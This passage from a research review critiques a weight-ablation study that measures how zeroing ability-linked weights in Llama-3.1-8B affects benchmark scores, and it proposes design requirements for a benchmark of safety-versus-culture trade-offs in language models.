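They chose ten abilities and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For every weight θ in the model's MLPs, they estimated its importance to an ability by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the model's loss L on that ability's questions:

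importance = |∂L/∂θ · θ|

They then set the most important 1.024% of these weights to zero, which gave one damaged model per ability, and ran each on ten standard benchmarks. The Ability Impact Score (AIS) measures how much of the original model's advantage over guessing is lost:

AIS = (original accuracy − accuracy after ablation) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

Llama-3.1-8B answers 77.1% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. Ablating the weights for inductive reasoning gave an AIS of 0.0635 on this benchmark, a loss of about 3.6 percentage points. A negative AIS means that accuracy rose. The table shows some of the scores for maths problems (GSM8K), logic questions (LogiQA) and programming (HumanEval).

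| Ablated ability | GSM8K | LogiQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.227 |
| Long-term knowledge | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.266 |
| Semantic relationships | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.328 |

Ablating the weights for long-term knowledge hurt the maths score more than ablating those for quantitative reasoning. Kim and colleagues take such results as evidence that benchmarks draw on a mixture of abilities, but the selected weights may instead be a poor match for the named abilities. Human experts matched the questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time, which is evidence that the questions test the right abilities but not that the right weights were chosen. The high scores on HumanEval may also have a simpler explanation, since one wrong symbol can break a program and almost any damage to the model would lower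 the result. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen weights would help to test this.

The negative scores are the most relevant to trade-offs because they suggest that one ability can interfere with another task, but they are tiny. Kim and colleagues describe gains of one to two percentage points on LogiQA, but an AIS of −0.010 on four-choice questions corresponds to a gain of at most about 0.7 points.

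Other numbers in the paper are also inconsistent. Ablating contextual recall lowered accuracy on a set of open questions from 17.9% to 12.0%, which should give an AIS of 0.33, but the paper's full list has 0.088. The exact values are therefore unreliable. Agreement between the profiles of three models was moderate, averaging 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The design is still worth copying because it measures how a change inside the model affects every benchmark and records whether each effect is positive or negative. But each benchmark has its own questions, so the design can't show whether a single answer gains on safety while losing on culture.

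### Requirements for a mechanistic trade-off benchmark

A benchmark that combined the strengths of both projects would need joint labels, meaning a separate score for every answer on every dimension. It should keep the prompts for which nobody finds a fully satisfactory answer. People should check a sample of the scores, and the benchmark should record who they are, because raters can disagree about values and culture. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues) studies how demographic differences between raters affect models trained on their feedback.

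Such a benchmark would also need pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. Suppose a host asks whether to pour a guest a glass of wine for a toast. A researcher could write four versions by varying whether refusing a toast is an insult and whether the guest is taking a medicine that makes alcohol dangerous. Safety and custom conflict only in the version where both are true, and a good answer there might suggest a toast without alcohol.

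If the medicine lowers the culture score by 5 points when there is no such custom and by 30 points when there is, the extra 25-point drop is evidence of a conflict. A researcher can also use the four versions as counterfactuals for activation patching, to look for the parts of the model that carry the information about the medicine and test whether they cause the extra drop.

The effects of an intervention should keep their signs:

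effect of i on j = score on dimension j after changing the parts tied to i − score before

Suppose an intervention raises the number of safe answers from 80 to 90 in 100 and lowers the number of culturally appropriate ones from 80 to 70. The average score doesn't change, and an unsigned measure such as entanglement would not show that cultural appropriateness got worse. The benchmark should also count changes on individual prompts. If the ten answers that became safe are the same ten that became inappropriate, the intervention traded cultural appropriateness for safety on those prompts. If they are different answers, the intervention had a side effect on other prompts, and a more selective correction might avoid it. Steering safety can affect cultural appropriateness differently from how steering cultural appropriateness affects safety, so researchers would need to intervene on each. They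 would also need to change randomly chosen parts of the model of the same size for comparison.

Finally, the benchmark would need held-out tests. With 112 domains, researchers could identify the relevant parts of the model using prompts about food and test them on prompts about festivals or funerals. The test answers should be scored by a different judge from the one that labelled the data, so that reproducing the first judge's mistakes doesn't count as success. Including a model with a deliberately planted trade-off would also help, since there is little reason to trust a method to find unknown conflicts if it can't find a known one.
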